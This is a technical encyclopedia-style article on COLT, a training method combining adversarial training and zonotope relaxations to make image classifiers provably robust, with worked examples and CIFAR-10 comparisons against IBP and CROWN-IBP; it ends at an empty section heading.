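# COLT: convex layerwise adversarial training for certifiably robust neural networks

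## Adversarial examples and the two ways to train against them

COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training) is a method for training image classifiers so that a computer can afterwards prove they resist small input changes. Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich presented it in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (2020) at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It combines two older methods, adversarial training and certified training, to address the limitations each had in 2019.

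An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that a neural network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every sample they tried, they built an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one set, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered image an ostrich. Random noise does far less damage. A classifier of handwritten digits was still right 51% of the time when noise made the images hardly readable, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to 0%. We therefore learn very little about a network's worst case by testing it on randomly disturbed images.

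To prove anything, one first has to fix which changes count. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε: with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an attacker may change every value by up to ε, each independently of the others. In symbols,

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every } i\}.$$

CIFAR-10, the standard test set in this field, consists of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. The usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255. Image files normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smaller radius lets each value change by up to two steps (under 1% of the range) and the larger by up to eight (about 3%). Even at 2/255, each of the 3,072 numbers can take five values, so the number of images in the ball has more than 2,000 digits, which is far too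 many to check one at a time.

### Robust training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the average of a loss L, a number that grows as the network's scores favour a wrong class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss anywhere in the ball around it:

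$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big].$$

Here f is the network, y is the correct label and the expectation is an average over the data. The inner maximum is the robust loss. If training could push this loss close to zero on an image, no allowed change to that image would fool the network.

That maximum is hard to compute. The networks use ReLU neurons, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and finding its extreme over a ball is easy. But some ReLUs are unstable, meaning their input may be negative or positive depending on the perturbation, and each one can double the number of on/off patterns to consider. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.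 *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an early exact solver. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), it can take several hours to find the smallest adversarial change to a single input on a network of 300 neurons.

Training would need such an answer for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, repeatedly, as the weights change. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues note in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) that this takes too much computation. Training methods therefore approximate the robust loss, either from below or from above.

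### A lower bound from attacks

Adversarial training approximates it from below, by attacking the network. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big).$$

PGD starts at a random point in the ball. At each step, it uses the gradient to move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π then brings any value outside the ball back into it. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the training attack took seven steps of size 2/255, and training then updated the weights on the altered image instead of the original. Every point the attack reaches lies inside the ball, so the loss there can't exceed the robust loss, but it may be lower by an unknown amount.

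When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a test image, the runs ended at many different peaks with nearly the same loss. This gave them some reason to hope that PGD falls only a little short of the worst case, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

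The defence works well against the attacks people have tried, but that is weaker than a guarantee. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed a handwritten eight that a network still classified correctly after a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts. Exhaustive search then found an allowed change that made the same network classify it as a two. Attackers have also broken several published defences that had looked successful against earlier attacks.

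### An upper bound from relaxations

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the robust loss. The set of outputs that the network can produce from inputs in the ball is non-convex and hard to optimise over. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, enclosed it in a larger convex set, called a convex relaxation, and trained against the worst point in that set. If no point in the relaxation favours a wrong class, then no perturbation within the ball can cause an error, whatever the attack. A point that does favour a wrong class does not prove that an error is possible, because it may correspond to no input.

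The simplest relaxation is a box. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries one lower bound l and one upper bound u for each neuron through the network, starting from x − ε and x + ε. At an affine layer, which multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, it works with the centre and half-width of each interval:

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(l+u), \quad r = \tfrac{1}{2}(u-l), \qquad \mu' = W\mu + b, \quad r' = |W|\,r,$$

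where |W| is W with every entry made positive. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it acts on the two ends separately, turning [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

At the last layer this yields a range for each logit, the raw score that the network gives a class. Gowal and colleagues then built the most pessimistic combination, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, rises when the correct score falls or a wrong one rises. Its value on these worst-case logits $\hat z$ therefore cannot be lower than the robust loss. Their training objective mixes it with the ordinary loss:

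$$\kappa\, L(f_\theta(x), y) + (1-\kappa)\, L(\hat z, y).$$

Training starts as plain classification, with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lowers κ to 1/2 and raises ε to its target. In their tests, the gradual rise in ε was necessary. Computing the bounds takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small digit classifier, each pass over the data took 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with PGD training, and two minutes with a later, faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

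Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, put the two approximations into one chain:

$$\text{adversarial loss} \ \le\ \text{robust loss} \ \le\ \text{certified loss}.$$

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbed inputs that an attack finds, but this doesn't limit the worst-case loss, because the attack may miss more harmful perturbations. Certified training does limit it by lowering an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If that bound is loose, however, the network is trained to avoid errors that no input could produce.

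Boxes can be very loose. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 2, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the IBP rule gives a half-width of 1 + 1 = 2 and hence the interval [−2, 2], because a box doesn't capture the fact that the two values are equal. A zonotope is a convex shape that keeps linear dependencies between neurons, so it would give exactly 0 in this example. It takes more computation than a box, and at an unstable ReLU it must also include values that the network cannot take.

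### Certifying a trained network

Certification happens after training, with the weights fixed. For each test image, a program called a verifier tries to prove that the network labels every point in the ball correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier succeeds (the COLT paper calls this certified robustness). Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

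An incomplete verifier uses a relaxation of the set of reachable outputs. It either proves that an image is robust or is inconclusive, and it is inconclusive for some images that are robust. A complete verifier uses the exact set, so given enough time it returns either a proof or an adversarial example for every image.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes a complete verifier that writes the network as linear constraints, plus a variable restricted to 0 or 1 for each unstable ReLU. Stable ReLUs need no such variable, so their number strongly affects the verifier's speed. For one digit classifier at ε = 0.1, the verifier found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust. Other complete verifiers use branch and bound. They try a relaxation first, and where it fails they split an unstable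 ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases, bound each separately, and keep splitting until the answer is clear.

In practice everyone sets a time limit, and a complete verifier that runs out of time has proved nothing about that image. Gowal and colleagues allowed ten minutes per image, then used a relaxation, and counted any image still unverified as an error. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the share of test images on which the network is robust, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A wide gap between them may mean that the attack was weak, the verifier was weak, or both.

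A certificate is also limited to one image, one radius and one kind of change. A proof at 2/255 does not establish robustness at 3/255, and each new image needs its own run of the verifier. The certificate also doesn't cover rotating or rescaling the image, which can change many pixel values by far more than ε. Balunović, Baader and colleagues developed separate relaxations for such changes in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. When the true label of a new image is unknown, a verifier can show only that the prediction is stable, and Wong and Kolter point out that a stable prediction may still be wrong.

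### Where the two approaches stood in 2019

Gowal and colleagues used both methods to train the same network designs on CIFAR-10. The results below are their error rates converted to accuracies.

| Radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 84.46% | 57.99% | no useful bound |
| 2/255 | IBP | 70.16% | 54.91% | 50.02% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 79.67% | 24.05% | no useful bound |
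| 8/255 | IBP | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% |

The 24.05% probably understates what adversarial training can achieve, since Mądry and colleagues got 45.8% with a larger network, though against a weaker attack. The blanks in the last column are a more serious problem. At 2/255, the PGD-trained network was truly robust on somewhere between almost none and 58% of the test images, and the solver could not narrow that range within its time limit. PGD training does not optimize for stable ReLUs or tight relaxations.

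Better relaxations looked unlikely to make such networks verifiable. Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best bounds obtainable by relaxing each layer's nonlinearity separately, the approach behind nearly all the fast verifiers of the time. The smallest radius at which PGD found an error was still 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius these bounds could prove safe, on both normally and robustly trained networks. The result does not cover complete verifiers or relaxations that treat several neurons jointly, but it suggested that training had to produce networks that were easier to verify.

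IBP did produce them, but their standard accuracy was lower than that of PGD-trained networks, by about 14 percentage points at 2/255 and 30 at 8/255. This is probably because the certified loss penalises a network for every output in the box, reachable or not, which pushes it towards simpler functions on which boxes are tight. At 8/255, IBP's own bounds certified 31.56% of images, nearly as many as the 32.04% certified by the far slower exact solver. At 2/255, they certified 44.12% against the solver's 50.02%, so the boxes missed a fair number of provable images even on a network trained for them. This was also the only CIFAR-10 setting where the improved version of Wong and Kolter's method, which uses a tighter relaxation, beat IBP, certifying 53.89%.

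Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, still describe certified networks as generally far less accurate on unaltered images than conventionally trained ones. In 2019 the open question was whether a network could keep most of the accuracy of PGD training and still be provably robust. Balunović and Vechev proposed running the attack inside the relaxation.

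## How COLT attacks hidden layers inside a convex relaxation

A convex relaxation fails to prove an image robust when it contains a point that the rest of the network misclassifies. Such a point, called a latent adversarial example, is a set of values for a hidden layer, whether or not any real input produces them. PGD can search for these points much as it searches for adversarial images. *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* therefore uses both a verifier and an adversary in every training iteration. The verifier tries to certify the network with a convex relaxation, the adversary searches that relaxation for a misclassified point, and the network trains on what the adversary finds.

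Training runs in stages. Stage 0 is PGD training on images, as in the work of Mądry and colleagues, with all the weights free to change. At each later stage j, COLT does the following:

1. It freezes the weights of the first j layers.
2. For each training image x, it encloses the values that layer j can take in a zonotope, written C_j(x).
3. It starts from a random point in C_j(x) and runs PGD to raise the loss of the remaining layers.
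4. It updates the remaining layers on the point where PGD stops.

When the stage ends, COLT freezes one more layer and repeats the procedure. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues ran COLT on a network with three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Training this network takes four stages, and in the last stage COLT updates only the two fully connected layers.

COLT relaxes only the frozen layers and computes the rest exactly, whereas IBP relaxes every layer at once. The set of worst cases used in training is therefore tighter early on and looser later.

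### Carrying a zonotope through the frozen layers

The zonotope at layer j has the form

$$C_j(x) = \{a_j + A_j e \ :\ e \in [-1,1]^{m_j}\}.$$

The vector a is the centre, and each entry of e is a noise term that ranges freely between −1 and 1. Each column of the matrix A gives the effect of one noise term on all the neurons, so the zonotope can represent dependencies between them. For example, two neurons with the same centre and the same row of A are equal at every point of the set.

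Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*, built a training method on top of COLT and wrote out its propagation rules. At the input, a₀ holds the midpoint of each pixel value's allowed range and A₀ is a diagonal matrix of half-widths, so there is one noise term per pixel value. An affine layer maps the zonotope exactly:

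$$a' = Wa + b, \qquad A' = WA.$$

A ReLU layer first needs the range of each neuron i. The noise terms do most harm when they all push the same way, so the range is

$$l_i = a_i - \sum_k |A_{ik}|, \qquad u_i = a_i + \sum_k |A_{ik}|.$$

If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes the neuron through unchanged. If u is at most 0, the output is 0. Both cases are exact. An unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u, has a kink inside its range that no single linear function can follow, so the zonotope covers it with a band between two parallel lines. The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). For an input z, the output becomes

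$$s z + \delta + \delta\, e_{\text{new}}, \qquad s = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \delta = \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}.$$

In terms of a and A, we multiply the neuron's centre and row by the slope s, add δ to the centre, and append a column to A that has δ in this neuron's row and zeros elsewhere. (The centre update that Xu and colleagues print lacks the added δ. Without it, the band would miss some outputs, including the one at z = u.)

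This step introduces all of the looseness. In the zonotope, e_new can take any value regardless of z, even though z alone determines the ReLU's output in the real network. Each unstable ReLU adds another such term.

### Turning projection into clipping

PGD's projection step is simple for the ball around an image, because each pixel value can be clipped separately. A zonotope has slanted faces, so projecting a point onto it means solving a quadratic optimisation problem. COLT would have to solve one for every image at every step.

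It avoids this by searching over e instead of over the neurons' values. Every point in the zonotope is x′ = a + Ae for some e in the cube, and every e in the cube gives a point in the zonotope. The attack can therefore repeat

$$e \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(e + \alpha A^{\top} \nabla_{x'} L(f^j(x'), y),\ -1,\ 1\big), \qquad x' = a + Ae,$$

where f^j is the part of the network after layer j. The factor Aᵀ comes from the chain rule, and it converts a gradient with respect to neuron values into one with respect to noise terms. The path differs from the one that true projection would take, since A stretches some directions more than others, but it never leaves the zonotope. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used eight steps with α = 0.25.

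### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and the margin of the correct class over the wrong one is 2.5 − w(h₁ + h₂), with w = 1 to begin with. The network is right whenever the margin is positive.

The true maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 2. When both ReLUs are on, the x₂ terms cancel and the sum is 2x₁. When only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which also cannot exceed 2. The worst true margin is therefore 0.5, so the network is robust.

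For the zonotope, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂. Both ReLU inputs range over [−2, 2], so s = 1/2 and δ = 1/2, and the rules give

$$h_1 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e_1 + \tfrac12 e_2 + \tfrac12 e_3, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e_1 - \tfrac12 e_2 + \tfrac12 e_4.$$

The sum is 1 + e₁ + ½e₃ + ½e₄, with a maximum of 3. The e₂ terms cancel because x₂ pushes the two neurons in opposite directions, and the zonotope preserves this relationship. IBP bounds each neuron separately in [0, 2], which gives a maximum of 4. Neither relaxation proves the network robust.

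Now freeze the hidden layer and attack it. Let the loss be the negative of the margin, start at e = 0 and take steps of 0.25. The gradient with respect to e is (1, 0, ½, ½). After four steps e₁ has reached 1, where clipping holds it, and after eight steps e₃ and e₄ have reached 1 as well. The attack ends at h = (1.5, 1.5), where the margin is −0.5. No input produces this point, because its entries add up to 3 and no real input gets past 2. (A start with e₂ at some other value would end elsewhere on the line from (2, 1) to (1, 2), with the same margin.)

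Training on this point lowers w, since the loss there is 3w − 2.5. Suppose w falls to 0.8.

| Set searched | Maximum of h₁ + h₂ | Worst margin, w = 1 | Worst margin, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real inputs | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Zonotope | 3 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| IBP box | 4 | −1.5 | −0.7 |

At w = 0.8, the zonotope proves robustness because it needs only w < 0.833. The box still doesn't, so training with IBP would have to push w below 0.625 to get a proof. A smaller w leaves the network less able to use h₁ and h₂ to tell other inputs apart, so training with the looser relaxation reduces accuracy more. COLT also gives up some accuracy, because the network was already robust at w = 1 and lowering w to 0.8 only made that provable.

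### The objective at each stage

The loss on latent adversarial examples is one of several terms in what COLT minimises. De Palma and colleagues write the objective at stage j, for each image and its label, as

$$\kappa\Big[\max_{x' \in C_j(x)} L(f^j(x'), y) + \rho_j \sum_i [-l_i]_+\,[u_i]_+\Big] + (1-\kappa)\max_{x' \in C_{j-1}(x)} L(f^{j-1}(x'), y) + \lambda \lVert\theta^j\rVert_1.$$

Here [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero, the sum runs over the neurons of layer j + 1, and θ^j denotes the weights not yet frozen. PGD only approximates the two maxima.

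The weight κ smooths the change from one stage to the next. Once COLT freezes a layer, the attack can reach values that it could not reach in the previous stage, and the loss may jump. COLT therefore starts each stage with κ = 0, where the loss uses only the previous stage's attack, and raises κ linearly to 1 during the first part of the stage. Stage 0 has no previous attack, so training moves from the loss on unaltered images to the PGD loss. (In IBP training, κ instead weights the ordinary loss and decreases.)

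The ρ term penalises unstable ReLUs. It is zero for a stable neuron and −ul for an unstable one, where −ul is the area of the zonotope's band around the ReLU. The penalty is 0.3 for a range of [−0.1, 3] but 2.4 for the equally wide [−1.55, 1.55], so it is lower for neurons that are almost always on or almost always off. Its gradient is also largest for whichever end of the range is nearer to zero. At [−0.1, 3], raising the lower end reduces the penalty thirty times as fast as lowering the upper end by the same amount, and raising it by only 0.1 makes the neuron stable.

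This penalty has a gradient only for the weights of layer j + 1, the next layer that COLT will freeze. Each layer is thus trained for one stage to be easy to relax before COLT freezes its weights. Balunović and Vechev set ρ to zero in the final stage, presumably because no later attack will need a zonotope for that layer.

The last term, ℓ1 regularisation, is the sum of the absolute values of the free weights. It favours small and zero weights, which keep the ranges in later layers narrow because each half-width is a sum of absolute values of entries in WA.

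COLT also trains at a larger radius than it will certify. De Palma and colleagues list training radii between 1.05 and 1.512 for the CIFAR-10 experiments, apparently as multiples of the certified radius, with the largest at the first stage and smaller ones after it. An image that withstands the attack at the larger radius may still be provably robust at the smaller one, even if PGD missed the worst point.

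### Estimating the bounds cheaply

The row sums of |A| take the most computation. In the network that De Palma and colleagues trained at 2/255, the first hidden layer has 32,768 neurons and the second has 8,192. If every ReLU in the first layer were unstable, the matrix A for the second layer would have a row for each of its neurons and a column for each first-layer neuron and each of the 3,072 pixel values, or about 294 million entries for a single image. Training would need a new matrix for every image in every batch.

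The attack does not need the full matrix A. To compute Ae, we can pass e through the frozen layers like an ordinary input, applying the weights at each affine layer and the slopes and new noise terms at each ReLU layer. Multiplying by Aᵀ is backpropagation through the same steps. The bounds are harder to compute without the full matrix, because taking absolute values is not linear and cannot be passed through the layers in this way.

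COLT estimates them with Cauchy random projections. The Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped distribution with such heavy tails that it has no mean. If we multiply independent standard Cauchy numbers R₁, R₂, … by fixed weights and add them up, the result is again a Cauchy variable, and its scale is the sum of the absolute weights:

$$\sum_k A_{ik} R_k \ \sim\ \Big(\sum_k |A_{ik}|\Big) \cdot \text{Cauchy}.$$

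The absolute value of a standard Cauchy variable has a median of 1. So to estimate each neuron's half-width, COLT draws several random vectors R with standard Cauchy entries, runs each through the frozen layers to get AR, and takes the median absolute result for each neuron. In the worked example, the input to the first ReLU is e₁ + e₂, its row of A is (1, 1), and the median of |R₁ + R₂| over many draws is close to 2, the correct half-width. This takes one pass per random vector instead of one per noise term.

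De Palma and colleagues rewrote COLT in another programming framework, where computing medians was slow, so they replaced the median with a geometric-mean estimator and clipped extreme draws. Standard accuracy was similar, which suggests that training does not depend much on the exact estimator.

However, the estimate can be too small. The band around a ReLU may then miss some values that the neuron takes, in which case C_j(x) is not strictly a relaxation. This is tolerable in training, but certification needs guaranteed bounds.

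### How far a low latent loss can be trusted

Even with exact bounds, a low training loss would prove nothing. In the worked example PGD was certain to find the worst point, because the margin was a linear function of h. In a real network more ReLU layers usually follow the attacked one, and PGD may miss the worst point, as it may on images. We then have two inequalities that share an upper end:

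$$\text{latent adversarial loss} \le \max_{C_j(x)} L(f^j), \qquad \text{robust loss} \le \max_{C_j(x)} L(f^j).$$

The loss that COLT trains on may be higher than the robust loss, because the attack can use points that no input reaches, or lower, because the attack can miss the point with the highest loss.

COLT therefore leaves the proof of robustness to a separate step after training. As Xu and colleagues describe, the verifier first uses linear relaxations alone. If these fail, it encodes the last layer exactly as a mixed-integer program. If that also fails, it adds at most 50 more on/off variables for the ReLUs after the last convolution and relaxes the rest. In the code from SRI Lab, ETH Zurich (2020), the group that invented COLT, training and certification are separate scripts, and only certification needs Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver.

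Fan and Li object that a lower latent loss need not mean better certified robustness. In their experiments, strong latent adversarial examples were easy to find when the relaxation was loose, and they lay far from its boundary. Training on such points, they argue, does not guarantee a tighter relaxation. This is weak evidence about COLT specifically, because they used their own training method and a single-step attack, and they report the observation without figures. But the structure of COLT supports their argument. The weights that determine C_j(x) are frozen during stage j, so lowering the latent loss cannot shrink that set and can only make the later layers more robust to points in it.

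COLT addresses this with regularisers. The penalty on unstable ReLUs influences the next relaxation before COLT uses it, and the ℓ1 term limits how much the ranges grow. Fan and Li object that neither guarantees a tighter relaxation and that each coefficient has to be chosen by hand. Both points are correct, but a training method can work well without such a guarantee, and experiments have to show whether this one does.

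Xu and colleagues' 2020 rerun at 2/255 gives some evidence. They saved the network after each stage, certified it, and ran a stronger 150-step latent attack on the third ReLU layer.

| After stage | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under latent attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 60.8% |
| 3 | 59.6% | 62.1% |

Later methods have passed the final figure. The two columns rise together, and the gap between them shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.5. On this network, resistance to latent attacks increased along with provability, as COLT requires. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gain comes from the latent attacks, because each stage also added 200 passes over the training data and the regularisers were active throughout.

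### What freezing layers costs

Freezing the earlier layers simplifies each stage. The weight gradient stops at the attacked layer, so COLT never has to differentiate through the zonotopes of the frozen layers, and the later layers train against a fixed set.

The tradeoff is that COLT cannot adjust an early layer after freezing it. In the worked example, all of the zonotope's looseness comes from two unstable ReLUs in the hidden layer. Adjusting the weights that feed them might be the best remedy, but those weights are already fixed when the latent attack exposes the problem, and only w can still change. The penalty on unstable ReLUs is meant to prevent this, but it has to be applied one stage earlier, before anyone can see which neurons will cause trouble. Fewer layers also remain trainable as the relaxation gets looser.

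The number of stages grows with the depth of the network, and each stage is a separate training run. Xu and colleagues' four stages took 800 passes over the data in total. Each stage can also have its own penalty weight, training radius and learning rate. Balunović and Vechev kept this manageable by tuning the values for the first stage and changing them by a fixed amount at each later one, but the size of that change also needs tuning. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the method's complexity and its stages make it relatively hard to use in practice.

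## CIFAR-10 results and the comparison with IBP and CROWN-IBP

In 2020 COLT set a record on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, but not at 8/255, the other usual radius. At 2/255 it reached 78.4% standard accuracy and 60.5% certified accuracy. *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* compares these results with 71.5% and 54.0% for the best concurrent work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) obtained those lower figures with CROWN-IBP, a refinement of IBP, in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. At 8/255 COLT reached 51.7% standard accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy, and CROWN-IBP had higher certified accuracy. Later methods have overtaken COLT at both radii.

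The lab's web page for *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* still shows 78.8% and 58.1% at 2/255. These figures come from an earlier version of the paper, which compared COLT with Wong and Kolter's improved method (68.3% and 53.9%).

The networks were fairly small. De Palma and colleagues, who replicated both experiments, list about 49,400 ReLUs for the network at 2/255 and about 16,600 for the one at 8/255, which has one fewer convolutional layer. Each network has about 2.1 million weights, nearly all of them in the first fully connected layer.

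The exact solvers of the time could not handle networks of this size on their own. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* describes them as limited to a small number of layers and neurons. Certification was slow even with mixed-integer programming reserved for images that the zonotope bounds could not settle. SRI Lab, ETH Zurich warns that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days and suggests splitting them across machines.

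### The 2022 rerun

De Palma and colleagues retrained COLT with its original settings, using three random seeds. They certified the networks with a newer branch-and-bound verifier, allowing up to 30 minutes per image, and attacked them repeatedly with a momentum-based gradient attack.

| Radius | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 78.37% | 65.66% | 61.88% |
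| 8/255 | 51.94% | 31.68% | 28.73% |

Standard accuracy was almost the same as in 2020, and the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.24 points for every figure. Certified accuracy rose by 1.4 points at 2/255 and 1.2 at 8/255, probably because the verifier was better.

The accuracy of COLT's networks under attack exceeds their certified accuracy by 3.8 percentage points at 2/255 and 3.0 at 8/255. In the PGD-trained network of Gowal and colleagues at 2/255, 58% of images withstood the attack, but almost none of these were certified. Most of the robustness that COLT's networks show under attack is therefore provable, as the method was designed to ensure.

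However, the verifier may suit COLT particularly well. De Palma and colleagues chose it partly because it had performed well on COLT-trained networks, which were one of the benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2021, an international competition for neural-network verifiers.

They also timed training on a single Nvidia Titan V graphics card. The original code took about 48 hours at 2/255 and 12.5 hours at 8/255. Their rewritten version took 8.5 and 2.9 hours, which means much of the original training time came from the implementation.

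### How CROWN-IBP computes its loss

CROWN-IBP keeps IBP's fast forward pass but adds a backward calculation that recovers some of the dependencies between neurons that boxes omit. This calculation bounds each margin, the correct class's score minus the score of one other class. The image is certified if every margin is provably positive over the whole ball.

The calculation has three steps:

1. IBP gives a range [l, u] for the input z of every ReLU.
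2. Starting from the margin, CROWN-IBP replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line. Where the ReLU's output lowers the margin, it uses the line above the ReLU, u(z − l)/(u − l). Where the output raises the margin, it uses a line below the ReLU, which is z if u is greater than |l| and 0 otherwise.
3. It substitutes the preceding affine layer into the result and repeats, until it has a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the image.

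If that linear function has coefficients g and constant d, its minimum over the ball is easy to compute:

$$\text{margin} \ \ge\ g^\top x + d - \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

In the earlier worked example, the margin is 2.5 − w(h₁ + h₂) and both ReLU inputs range over [−2, 2]. Both outputs lower the margin, so we use the upper lines:

$$h_1 \le \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1, \qquad h_2 \le \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+1.$$

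The x₂ terms cancel, so h₁ + h₂ is at most x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This matches the zonotope bound and is tighter than IBP's bound of 4. In deeper networks, CROWN-IBP is usually looser than a zonotope because it still uses boxes to compute the ranges [l, u] in later layers.

The older CROWN method runs this backward calculation for every hidden neuron as well. CROWN-IBP runs it only for the outputs, so with ten classes it takes roughly ten times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass.

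Training then uses a weighted mixture of the two bounds:

$$\kappa\, L(f_\theta(x), y) + (1-\kappa)\, L\big(-[(1-\beta)\,\underline m_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\, \underline m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}],\ y\big).$$

Each $\underline m$ is a list of lower bounds on the margins. Any mixture of two valid lower bounds is also valid, so the second loss is still an upper bound on the robust loss. As in IBP training, κ weights the ordinary loss.

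Zhang and colleagues set β differently at the two radii. At 2/255 they kept it at 1, so the network trained on the tighter bound throughout. At 8/255 they lowered it from 1 to 0 as the training radius grew, so training used the tighter bound only in the early part, when IBP is least stable, and ended with the plain IBP loss.

### Which CROWN-IBP figures to compare

Published comparisons give different accuracies for CROWN-IBP at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues list 54.50% standard and 30.50% certified accuracy. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) lists 46.29% and 33.38%. Both pairs are valid results from different training runs.

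The first pair matches the original experiment in which κ falls from 1 to 0.5, which keeps half the weight on standard accuracy. With κ at 0 throughout, Zhang and colleagues certified more images, but standard accuracy was much lower. The second pair comes from a 2020 implementation by Kaidi Xu, Zhouxing Shi and others, who changed how the loss enters the bound calculation. This pair is close to the original result for κ = 0.

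The table gives the original error rates as accuracies, alongside results from the rerun of COLT. The IBP and CROWN-IBP results are for the same large network.

| Radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP, κ = 0 | 61.46% | 50.28% | 44.79% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP, κ = 0 | 71.52% | 59.72% | 53.97% |
| 2/255 | COLT, rerun | 78.37% | 65.66% | 61.88% |
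| 8/255 | IBP, κ from 1 to 0.5 | 50.99% | 31.86% | 27.32% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP, κ from 1 to 0.5 | 54.53% | 34.26% | 30.45% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP, κ = 0 | 45.98% | 34.58% | 33.06% |
| 8/255 | COLT, rerun | 51.94% | 31.68% | 28.73% |

COLT beats CROWN-IBP on every measure at 2/255, but at 8/255 it does worse on every measure than the CROWN-IBP network whose training loss keeps half its weight on ordinary accuracy.

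COLT was about level with plain IBP at 8/255, where the exact solver certified 27.1% for the IBP network. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% there, much more than COLT, but they told Zhang and colleagues that their network needed an additional PGD loss during training.

### What separates the three methods

| | IBP | CROWN-IBP | COLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | upper bound on the robust loss | tighter upper bound, or a mixture with IBP's | loss at a point that an attack finds in the relaxation; may lie above or below the robust loss |
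| Layers trained | all together | all together | only those after the frozen layers |
| Suitable verifier | IBP's own bounds | IBP or CROWN-IBP bounds | mixed-integer programming or branch and bound |
| Main training cost | about two forward passes for the bounds | IBP's cost plus a backward calculation for each class | an eight-step attack at every update, and a full training run for each stage |

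COLT has no term for the certified loss itself, as Fan and Li point out, which makes the choice of verifier more important. An IBP-trained network already has tight interval bounds, and a verifier that is better on ordinary networks may do worse on it. On one small CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained with IBP at 8/255, IBP's own bounds certified 26.7% of the images, CROWN certified 17.3%, and Wong and Kolter's relaxation certified 8.6%. This is possible because neither IBP's box nor the linear relaxation always contains the other. The linear relaxation's lower line for an unstable ReLU can go below zero, while IBP's range for the ReLU's output never does.

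### Network size, verifiers and tuning

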